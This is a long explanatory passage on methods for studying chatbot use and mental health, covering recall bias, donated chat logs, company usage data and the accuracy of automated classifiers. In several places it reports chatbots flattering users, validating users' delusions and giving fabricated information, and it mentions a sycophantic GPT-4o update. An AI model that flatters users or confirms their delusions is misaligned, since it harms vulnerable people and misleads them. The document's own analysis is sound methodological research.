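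Averages also described the extremes poorly. Light users tended to underestimate their use and heavy users to overestimate it. According to *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study*, ten cases and no controls reported spending more than 12 hours a day on calls.

Bouaoun, Byrnes and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Recall and Selection Biases on Modeling Cancer Risk*, tested whether such errors could explain the whole result. They simulated 5,000 studies in which phones had no effect, each with 1,000 cases and 2,000 controls. The cases had 10% more random scatter in their answers than the controls and tended to overstate their use. The average odds ratio for the heaviest tenth of users was 1.91, and 93% of the simulated studies produced a false but statistically significant association. The researchers concluded that the increase in Interphone was most likely an artefact.

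The figure of 1.91 probably exaggerates the bias. On average, the simulated cases overstated their call time by about 40% and the simulated controls did not overstate theirs, whereas Vrijheid and colleagues had found an overstatement of about 40% in both groups. The runs in which the groups differed only in scatter are more informative. Of those runs, 29% produced a false association for the heaviest users, compared with 11% when both groups had the same scatter. People in a group whose answers vary more are more likely to be placed in the highest category by mistake, even if the group's average is right.

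The same could happen in a chatbot survey. Daily users, at the top of the scale, were only 10.3% of the Perlis sample. If depressed people answered with more random error, they would be over-represented among daily users even if they had no tendency to exaggerate.

COSMOS, a cohort study, avoided recall bias by asking people about their phone use before they became ill. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 264,574 adults in five European countries who answered questions between 2007 and 2012 about their past and current phone use. The researchers obtained three months of operator records for some of them, used these to correct everyone's estimated call time, and found new tumours through national cancer registers. Follow-up started six months after the questionnaire, in case an undiagnosed tumour was already affecting someone's memory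 or phone use.

After a median of seven years, doctors had diagnosed 149 gliomas. For each additional 100 hours of call time, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which groups develop a disease, was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.02). For the heaviest tenth of users it was 1.07, but the interval ran from 0.62 to 1.86 because that group had only 20 gliomas. COSMOS therefore found no sign of a 40% increase among the heaviest users but does not exclude one. In a published comment, Moskowitz, Frank and colleagues called the study methodologically flawed, and Feychting's team published a reply.

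Participants in COSMOS still misremembered their calls, but a later diagnosis could not have influenced their answers, and that matters more for avoiding a false association than accurate memory does. A similar study of chatbot users would need a gap like the six months in COSMOS, and perhaps a longer one, since low mood can build up for a long time before it reaches the threshold for depression.

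### Reports and records of harm

Much of the evidence on delusions comes from people who already suspect a chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Clinicians who read the accounts found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102, and found that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately on both points.

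Everyone who filled in the form had already decided that the chatbot was involved, and the form encouraged them to describe it that way. Relatives had to answer the question "How did their behavior or emotions change after connecting with the AI?", which presupposes a change. The relatives' form had no question about how often or how long the person had used the chatbot. The writers mentioned intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts (23%), and only 64 accounts gave the length of use (median 12 months). Because people chose what to mention, the other 77% may have included many intensive users. Morrin and colleagues warn against treating an unmentioned outcome as one that did not occur.

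A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the first-hand accounts and 9% of the second-hand ones. The relatives' form had no question about diagnoses, which probably explains much of the gap. A researcher who pooled the accounts without noticing this would underestimate how many of these people had been ill before.

In most of the 86 accounts that dated the harm, it began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may merely reflect the growth in chatbot use, but they also note the sycophantic GPT-4o update of that April and the introduction of memory across chats. The timing of the reporting form could also explain the pattern, because it went online on August 7, 2025, and people remember recent events most easily and are most likely to report them. The dates are therefore weak evidence that the update caused the harm.

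The accounts are still useful. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide, and a warning system has to accept unverified reports to work quickly. But the accounts contain no comparison group, so researchers cannot calculate even a biased odds ratio from them. Morrin and colleagues present them as preliminary signals and make no claim about causes or how common such harm is.

Medical records avoid self-selection by angry or frightened families, but they depend on what clinicians write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and his colleagues searched the September 2022 to June 2025 records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found matches in 181 notes about 126 patients. The notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm, most often worse delusions. Another 32 patients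 seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

The study identified patients whose notes connected a chatbot with their symptoms, but the researchers had no measure of how much any patient used one. The study therefore could not show that increased use may worsen delusions and mania, although Fortune (2026) wrote that it did.

The notes of 0.23% of the Danish patients mentioned chatbots. The German clinic asked all new patients the same question before they saw a clinician, and 245 of the 812 who answered (30.1%) said they had used a chatbot for mental health. The German survey took place later and in a different country, so the Danish share was probably lower. But even if only 3% of the Danish patients had used chatbots this way, that would be about 1,600 people, and the notes would have recorded fewer than one in twelve of them.

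Clinicians have more reason to record a patient's chatbot use when they suspect it is causing harm. Suppose that 30% of patients use chatbots, that delusions worsen in 10% of users and 10% of non-users, and that clinicians record chatbot use for 5% of the users who get worse and 1% of the other users. A study that used these records to measure exposure would find an odds ratio of about 5, even though chatbot use had no effect and no patient was wrongly recorded as a user.

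Østergaard and his colleagues did not calculate such a ratio, and they warned that nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, a summary of the study, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff and calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but clinicians probably overlook harmless use even more often. The 38 patients therefore do not measure the total harm in the region or the share of users who come to harm.

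### Better questions and daily sampling

Records would be far more useful if clinicians routinely asked about chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, recommends that clinicians consider asking which models patients use, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on work and relationships. For research, clinicians would have to ask every patient, because asking only those with delusions would add detail to the records without removing the bias. Even at the German clinic, 236 of 1,048 patients left the main question blank, although Diel and colleagues estimated from age, sex and diagnosis that chatbot use was about as common among them as among those who answered.

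Surveys can measure use more accurately by naming the product and offering ranges of time. In *Wired to be connected?*, a small study of phone use, people who reported spending 10 to 20 minutes a day on Facebook averaged 24 minutes in the logs, and those who reported 20 to 40 minutes averaged 41. However, actual use among the 16 people who chose 10 to 20 minutes ranged from 5 to 66 minutes. Answers like these can separate light users from heavy ones on average, but they are a poor guide to a particular person's use.

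Asking about a shorter, more recent period also helps. The 495 adolescents in the tracking study averaged 1.64 hours a day on social media according to their phones. Their average estimate for the tracking period, given just after it ended, was 1.63 hours, while their average estimate for the past year was 1.44. The first estimate may have been closer partly because it covered the same days that the phones had recorded. For chatbots, a researcher could ask about yesterday instead of a typical week, with separate questions about the number of conversations and the length and topic of the longest one. Yesterday may be unusual for one person, but unusual days roughly cancel out over a large sample.

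In *experience sampling*, people answer a few short questions on their phones several times a day for a week or more. They have little to reconstruct or add up when they only have to remember the past three hours, and their repeated answers can show a shift from asking work questions to confiding in the chatbot. A social media paper listed on Plaudit, a site where researchers endorse articles, found that such reports predicted outcomes about as well as digital traces did. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the reports were accurate, because a person's mood when answering can affect both the reported use and the reported outcome.

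Frequent questions may also change behaviour, since people who must report every chat may start to have fewer. Others will still hide chats that embarrass them. If people ignore the prompts most often while absorbed in a long conversation, the method will undercount the heaviest use.

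## Usage records: what logs capture and what they miss

Usage records come from platforms, devices, browsers or exported chat histories. They don't depend on a person's memory or willingness to answer survey prompts, so low mood can't distort them the way it may distort an answer. But each type of record covers only part of a person's chatbot use, and mood can still affect whether researchers get the record.

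| Record | Who controls it | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | The company | Messages on its own service, with times and model versions | Other companies' chatbots |
| Exported histories | The user, who may donate them | Text and times of chats still in the account | Deleted chats, other accounts |
| Browser extensions | The researchers, with the user's consent | Exchanges in one browser, as they happen | Phone apps, other browsers |
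| Metered web panels | A research firm that installs tracking software | Visits to all websites, with their times | The text of chats, most phone apps |
| Company-run aggregate tools | The company | Counts and summaries of conversations | Any one person's use |
| Public chat collections | Anyone who downloads them | Full text of volunteers' chats | The volunteers' other chats and, usually, who they are |

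### Apps, accounts and missing chats

Phone apps are the largest gap in web panels. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had installed tracking software. Only 13% visited the website of a chatbot or similar tool that month, whereas a third of adults in an August 2024 survey said they had ever used a chatbot. Part of the difference arises because the browsing data covered one month and the survey asked about any past use. But the software also tracked only web browsers on registered devices, so it missed the ChatGPT app and most office computers, much as the Chrome histories in the California study did. If 26% of the panel had used a chatbot that month, the record's sensitivity would be 50%, and 15% of the people it classed as non-users would be users.

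Unlike platform logs, web panels cover what people do online when they are not using a chatbot. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used the measurement firm Comscore's records of browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They estimate that taking up ChatGPT raised the leisure share of a household's browsing time by about 30 percentage points and left time on productive tasks unchanged. Platform logs could not have produced that estimate, because the leisure took place on other websites. However, the panel did not include phones, so some of the extra leisure on the computer may have moved there from a phone. The panel also tracks computers rather than individuals, so a parent and a teenager who share a laptop count as one user.

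Platform logs combine the use of everyone who shares an account. A couple who each spend 40 minutes a day on one ChatGPT subscription appear as one person with 80 minutes. If researchers survey only one of them, they will match one person's depression score with two people's use.

Logs also understate exposure when people use several products, because a company's logs are complete for its own service but don't cover any other. Most of the Belgian students who used Snapchat's My AI also used ChatGPT, so Snapchat's logs alone would have left out part of their exposure.

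Exported histories contain only what is in the account at the time of export. If a woman deletes her chats about her marriage but keeps the ones about recipes, the file she donates will lack the conversations that matter most, and it may not show that anything is missing. Several chatbots also offer a temporary mode that keeps a chat out of the history. Companies may hold data for longer, but how long can vary by user. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a five-year retention period for people who let the company use their chats to improve its models. A long-term study based on those logs would have the fullest records for people comfortable with sharing. The change did not apply to the company's work, government and education products.

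The length of a voice conversation is hard to estimate from its transcript. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a half-hour conversation produces about 4,500 words, which most people could read in under 20 minutes. Researchers who estimate time from the amount of text need to know which chats were spoken and which were typed.

A browser extension can catch chats that people later delete, because it reads each exchange as it happens. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues tested one for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users (*Safety Nudges*, 2026). It sent each exchange to an external model, which checked for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and overconfidence, and it displayed a warning when the model found one. This gives a reply-by-reply record of the chatbot's behaviour, which is close to what a study of false beliefs needs. But one participant reported putting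 less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them, so the measurement had changed the exposure. Removing the warnings would avoid that effect, though people who know that software is reading their chats may hold back anyway.

### How the end of a session changes the minutes

Chat histories record when each message was sent, but not how long anyone spent on it. To estimate time spent, researchers must therefore decide which gaps between messages count as use. They usually set an *inactivity cut-off*, so that a new session begins when the gap between two messages exceeds a chosen limit. Comscore's limit is 30 minutes.

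Suppose someone sends messages at 20:00, 20:04, 20:09, 20:31, 21:13, 21:16, 23:40 and 23:43. The gaps are 4, 5, 22, 42, 3, 144 and 3 minutes. If each session lasts from its first message to its last, the total time depends on how long a gap has to be to end a session. The total is 15 minutes with a 10-minute cutoff, 37 with a 30-minute cutoff, 79 with a 60-minute cutoff, and 223 if the whole evening counts as one session.

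| Cut-off | Sessions | Minutes in each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 | 9, 0, 3, 3 | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 31, 3, 3 | 37 |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 76, 3 | 79 |
| None | 1 | 223 | 223 |

The person may have spent the 22-minute gap reading a long answer or washing up, and the timestamps would be the same either way. The message at 20:31 adds no time under the 10-minute rule because a session with one message has no length. Some researchers would add a fixed allowance to each session for reading the last reply. A two-minute allowance changes the totals to 23, 43, 83 and 225, which narrows the range a little.

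A short cut-off can also affect some kinds of use more than others. Someone who writes a long message about a failing marriage every 12 minutes for two hours sends 11 messages. These count as 11 sessions and zero minutes of use under the 10-minute rule, and as one session of 120 minutes under the 30-minute rule. If people in distress write longer messages, the short rule will misclassify their use more often than other people's, and the error will be differential even though logs don't depend on recall.

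InVivoGPT, a collection of ChatGPT histories that Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, shows the effect of having no cut-off. They paid 300 people to request their data from OpenAI and donate it, which produced 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply) from December 2022 to January 2026. The average conversation had 6 turns and a "duration" of 16.6 hours, with a standard deviation of 199 hours. If these were hours of use, the average participant would have chatted for nearly 11 hours a day for almost two years. The durations are probably this long because people return to old conversations days or weeks later. The paper treats the average duration as a sign that participants had "substantially longer conversations" than users of another service, but the number of turns is much better evidence for that.

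People can also get usage totals directly from a company. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, compares a dashboard that Anthropic introduced in July to a phone's screen-time tool. Study participants could copy figures from such a tool in a minute or two, but researchers would have to accept the company's rule for idle time.

### Who donates their chats

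The other difficulty with exported histories is that most people do not share them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Of these, 237 (21%) also donated chats, totaling 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions.

Companionship appeared far more often in the chats than in the survey answers. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, although 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. Among donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship, which is a lenient test because each donated about 20 sessions. The paper also reports that 47.8% of those who had not chosen companionship had at least one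 such conversation. Both figures cannot be true of the donors, because about 205 of the 237 would have had to choose companionship, and only about 133 people in the entire survey did.

The study's main results are about well-being, which participants rated on six items. People who chose companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among those who used the chatbots more intensively (a further −0.31) and those who disclosed more about themselves (−0.38). Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to choose companionship, so isolation may explain part of the association. The survey was cross-sectional, so a later 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users was better suited to determining the direction of the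 association.

Although the researchers had logs, they measured "intensity" in these results with a questionnaire. Its seven items are in the supplement to the 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* version of *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Only one asks for time per day, in six bands from under 10 minutes to over 3 hours. Others ask whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. A high score therefore reflects enthusiasm as well as use, and enthusiastic people may also rate their lives more highly. When Zhang and colleagues separated behaviour from attitude, the two parts correlated at 0.88 and the results were essentially the same.

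The supplement contradicts itself on who donated. The text states that donors had higher interaction intensity, but in the regression table it cites, the coefficient for intensity is −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.38), so each extra point of intensity was associated with about 43% lower odds of donating. The table's caption agrees with the table. The text is therefore probably a slip, and intensive users were less likely to donate than others with the same tenure, self-disclosure and well-being. A simple comparison of donors with non-donors could still show the opposite, because intensive users tended to have longer tenure, and people with longer tenure were more likely to donate. People who disclosed more were also more likely to donate, as were people with lower well-being.

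Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a *Heckman selection model*, but the correction deserves little confidence. The model has two equations. The first uses facts known about everyone to predict who donates. The second estimates the relationship of interest among donors, with an extra term for how likely each was to donate. Their first equation included tenure, gender, age and relationship status but left out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, three of the strongest predictors of donation in their table. The model can allow for omitted factors, but only under strong assumptions about how the unexplained parts of the two equations are related. It also works best with a variable that affects donation but does not directly affect the outcome. In the regression on the share of companionship sessions, only tenure could be that variable, and it barely predicted donation in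 the selection equation (0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.16).

Donated chat logs can show a false association between heavy use and depression even when every log is accurate, although an unusual group of donors does not always produce one. Suppose that chatbots have no effect, that 200 of 1,000 users are heavy users, and that 30% of both heavy and light users are depressed. Depressed heavy users may want somebody to look into what happened to them, so suppose that 40% of them donate their chats, compared with 20% of everyone else. The donors will include 52 heavy users, 24 of them depressed, and 160 light users, 48 of them depressed. Among donors, the odds ratio for depression in heavy users compared with light users is 2.0.

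Suppose instead that heavy users donate half as often as light users whatever their mood, and depressed people donate twice as often as healthy people whatever their use. The donors would be just as unrepresentative, but the odds ratio among them would be 1, the correct value. The bias arises when the combination of heavy use and depression affects donation beyond their separate effects. The table in the supplement reports separate tests for intensity and well-being but none for the two combined, so it cannot show whether the donated chats have this problem.

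InVivoGPT also accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on ChatGPT, so people who tried it and soon stopped are missing. Karnam and colleagues report that participants turned to more sensitive topics over time, and that the share of conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the chatbot rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Part of such a trend could come from later adopters joining the sample, because only people who started early have chats from 2023. The files include the date of each message and the model that answered it, so researchers can compare the same person before and after an update such as the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025.

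### Public collections

Researchers can avoid recruiting donors by using chats that are already public. The best known collection, WildChat, came from two free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), visitors agreed twice to the release of their conversations, and WildChat is probably the best public dataset even though its users are unrepresentative. Few people would discuss marriage problems with a chatbot that publishes the conversation, and those who do may not be typical.

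WildChat also has no accounts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links conversations through scrambled internet addresses, but a household or a whole university may share one address. The study removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Its main analysis also excludes everything from September 2024 onwards because automated requests had flooded the service. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had a single conversation, and that only 837 of its 2.6 million users met the entry rules for InVivoGPT.

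Other collections have different biases. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots. Users chose which conversations to share, so the collection probably favours funny or impressive ones. *Clio* (2024) mentions a million queries from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, where many visitors are probably testing chatbots rather than confiding in them.

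The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, combines seven existing datasets to check what companies publish about use. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, reports that it covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Shayne Longpre, who co-led the work, told Guo that "no single company report tells the whole story". *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent company reports omit erotic content entirely, while Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of donated Character.AI sessions. The Observatory has only about five conversations per user, so it is better suited to studying what people talk about than to measuring an individual's exposure.

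### What companies let outsiders measure

Companies hold far larger records but typically publish only summaries of them. Google's first report on how people use its AI products drew on 15 million anonymised conversations (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). A sample that large gives precise estimates of the share of conversations on each topic, but without information about the users, researchers can't use it to find out whether any of them became depressed.

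In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders choose the questions. Three groups took part in a pilot: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the rules:

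- Each group wrote a fixed set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.
- The researchers received counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, and never a conversation itself. The system dropped any group below a minimum size.
- Each study had its own random sample. All of it came from personal accounts, so business customers and people who reach Claude through other companies' software were absent.
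- Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and content that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other say over the findings.

Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, and told the researchers why. Nobody could read the conversations to check Claude's answers, which was a larger difficulty. The teams tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and Anthropic withdrew the results of one Oxford question. The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff time, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to expanding it.

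The Oxford group's early results include a link, within conversations, between warmth in Claude's replies and positive feeling in users' messages. The pilot could not show whether people who often have such conversations are better or worse off a year later, because it did not measure their health or follow accounts over time. Separate totals for chatbot use and health cannot show this either, because they leave out how many people are counted in both. Suppose a company reports that 200 of 1,000 users confide in its chatbot, and a survey of the same 1,000 finds that 300 are depressed. Those totals would be the same whether 60 or 120 of the depressed people were among the 200 who confide. With 60, the rate of depression is 30% in both groups. With 120, it is 60% among those who confide and 22.5% among the rest.

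Someone has to match each person's chatbot use to that person's outcomes before the data are aggregated, but the researchers need not hold the data themselves. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, according to Harvard D3, an outside vendor held the employment and demographic data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries. They received results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A similar arrangement could match depression scores to messages if the users agreed.

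Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) relates the well-being of Claude users to their recorded use. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. On the Claude.ai chat service, active minutes, active days, number of conversations and tenure had almost no relationship with any of four well-being scores. People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all four, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.36.

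Anthropic concludes that how people approached AI was more closely linked to well-being than how much they used Claude. But two features of the data would make the amount of use look less important than it is. First, deliberate use and well-being were both measured by the same questionnaire, and someone who answers favourably about one may do the same about the other. Minutes of use come from logs, so they don't share this bias. Second, the logs cover only Claude, so someone who spends five minutes a day on Claude and three hours on ChatGPT counts as a light user. Anthropic also wrote its own well-being questions instead of using validated scales. The near-zero result for minutes is still useful evidence against a large effect of time spent on Claude itself, at least among existing users willing to answer a survey.

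### Legal routes to the data

In the European Union, researchers have two main ways to obtain usage records without depending on a company's goodwill. The first is Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to obtain the personal data that a company holds about them. This right clearly covers chatbots, and InVivoGPT relied on it. But it belongs to the user, so researchers must persuade participants one at a time, which introduces donation bias. About half of the InVivoGPT participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives them no such right, and they presumably used the export function that OpenAI offers to everyone.

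Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Private chatbot conversations fit the Act's definition of a platform poorly, because a platform spreads its users' content to the public. A chatbot's web search function is closer to the definition of a search engine. Google Search is already designated, so its AI answers have a stronger claim to be covered than a stand-alone companion app, which may also have too few users to qualify. For the companion services that matter most to research on loneliness, asking users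 for their own histories will often be the only legal way to get the data.

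## Classifying conversations automatically to measure their content

Researchers who obtain people's chat histories still have to turn them into numbers, and there is usually too much to read. At two minutes each, the 138,231 conversations in InVivoGPT would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Most teams therefore use a language model to sort the text into categories. A model used this way is called a *classifier*.

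Researchers write a question, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name, and send it to a language model with the text of a conversation. The model answers yes, no or unsure. The researchers combine its answers into a label for each conversation, and the labels into a number for each person, such as the share of their conversations that contain a pet name. People should then read a sample of the same conversations and answer the same question, to measure how often the model is right. This check is expensive and raises privacy problems, and studies tend to do little of it.

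### Affective use of ChatGPT

The pet-name question is one of 25 written for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The questions are meant to measure *affective use*, meaning use for emotional reasons such as seeking support or managing a mood. Five broad questions ask whether a conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. Twelve narrower ones concern the user's messages, six concern the chatbot's, and two concern a message and its reply together. The researchers ran a narrow question only if the answer to a related broad one was yes, and otherwise recorded a no. This saves a lot of computing, but it probably misses cases such as a chatbot calling a user "sweetie" in a chat about recipes.

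They checked each classifier against a small set of internal example conversations, and the paper gives no sensitivity or specificity for any of them.

The platform analysis ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. It compared *power users* of Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, with a control group of randomly sampled voice users. Power users had ranked among the day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages at least once since late 2024. They triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

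Phang and colleagues then looked at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most questions, the classifier answered yes in fewer than 1% of the typical user's conversations, or never. Among the top tenth of users, yes answers were regular, and a few users got them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of affective use, so a study that averages over all users could miss an effect confined to this group.

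That conclusion is plausible, but the analysis shows less than it seems to. The researchers ranked people separately for each question, so the results do not show that the same people ranked highest on all of them. A person with only two voice conversations also scores 50% if one of them is about a personal problem. And heavy voice users are unusual. In a separate sample of 398,707 chats, most classifiers gave a positive result 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text.

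The best evidence that the classifiers measure something real comes from a pop-up survey on the ChatGPT website, which drew 4,076 responses. The researchers could link about 400 respondents, all of whom spoke mostly English, to their classifier results. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and some narrower ones, such as those for expressing affection and seeking support. But a classifier that gave ten times too many yes answers could show the same pattern, so the survey does not establish how common affective use is.

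When researchers classify each message and flag a whole conversation if any message is flagged, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a conversation of 10 messages has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Because heavy users tend to have longer conversations, the measure of content partly reflects how much people use the chatbot.

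Phang and colleagues used this rule in their accompanying trial and tested a correction. If m of a conversation's N messages got a yes, the corrected score is the probability that a random draw of K messages would include at least one of them:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one yes in 50 messages and K set to 10, the score is 0.2 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others', but they still tended to have the most affective conversations.

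### Rare categories

OpenAI later published estimates for much rarer and more serious content. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

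The first column gives the share of weekly users, not of conversations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. In the suicide row, the share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, but the share of users includes only explicit ones.

When a category is rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If 1,500 of a million conversations (0.15%) involve suicidal planning, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 others. Only about 12% of the flagged conversations would involve suicidal planning.

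| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No suicidal planning | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of conversations, and this *apparent prevalence* is more than seven times the true prevalence. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged conversations (12%) are true positives. If a study used the flagged conversations as its exposed group, about seven in eight of them would not belong there.

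Classifiers can wrongly flag conversations that are not even close to what they are meant to detect. According to *Clio*, Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs, because CVs contain personal information. They had also flagged players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The announcement does not give the system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether the company corrected its estimates for false alarms. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, specificity must be at least 99.85%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed that share. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be about 0.06%. A classifier also has to be more accurate to count people than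 to count conversations. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, someone who has 30 conversations in a week has a 3% chance of being counted by mistake.

### Correcting for false alarms

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the apparent prevalence. Flagged conversations are either real cases that the classifier caught or other conversations that it flagged by mistake, so

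apparent = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true prevalence gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists have used for screening tests since the late 1970s:

true = (apparent + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0015, the right answer. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in the specificity changes the result greatly.

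| Specificity assumed | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.8% | −0.07% (impossible) |
| 98.9% | 0.04% |
| 99.0% | 0.15% |
| 99.1% | 0.26% |
| 99.5% | 0.71% |

The estimate depends much less on sensitivity. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% or 100% instead of 90% gives 0.17% or 0.13%. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 conversations that people have read and found not to belong to the category. Finding no false positives among 300 such conversations shows only that specificity is probably above 99%.

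A newer set of company figures has the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's tools to rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for several kinds of *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. It rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential for distorting beliefs, a level that covers replies confirming a delusion and replies containing fabricated information. This figure and OpenAI's similar 0.07% for psychosis or mania don't confirm each other, because OpenAI's is a share of people and is based on the user's symptoms, whereas this one is a share of conversations and is based mostly on what the chatbot wrote.

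The researchers used a cheaper model to discard irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,233. The 0.076% rated severe corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those the stronger model rated. If it wrongly rated 1 in 100 as severe, these errors could account for the entire figure.

The published checks cannot rule this out. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and 96% to within one of four levels. The second figure is lenient for this purpose because it counts a moderate case rated severe as a match. The researchers chose many of the conversations because an earlier classifier had rated them severe, so the sample is better for testing whether the model recognises severe cases than for finding out how often it flags ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues say that readers should not treat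 their rates as precise. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, against under 1% of those on software. This difference is probably more reliable than any single rate, because false alarms would have to be many times more common in one subject than in the other to produce it.

### The wording of the question

A classifier's errors depend heavily on the question it is given. One question in Phang and colleagues covers signs of dependency, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, but its indicators include frustration at the chatbot "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose". Read literally, that includes a programmer swearing at bad code, if the conversation has already passed the broad filter.

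Studies also treat fiction differently. The same team told its model to ignore the content of any story that a user wanted help writing. Sharma and colleagues' results for moderate vulnerability include a group of long role-plays in which fictional characters harm themselves or think about suicide, though it was unclear what these themes meant to the users personally. The two sets of questions could therefore lead the same model to classify the same chat differently, even if it made no mistakes.

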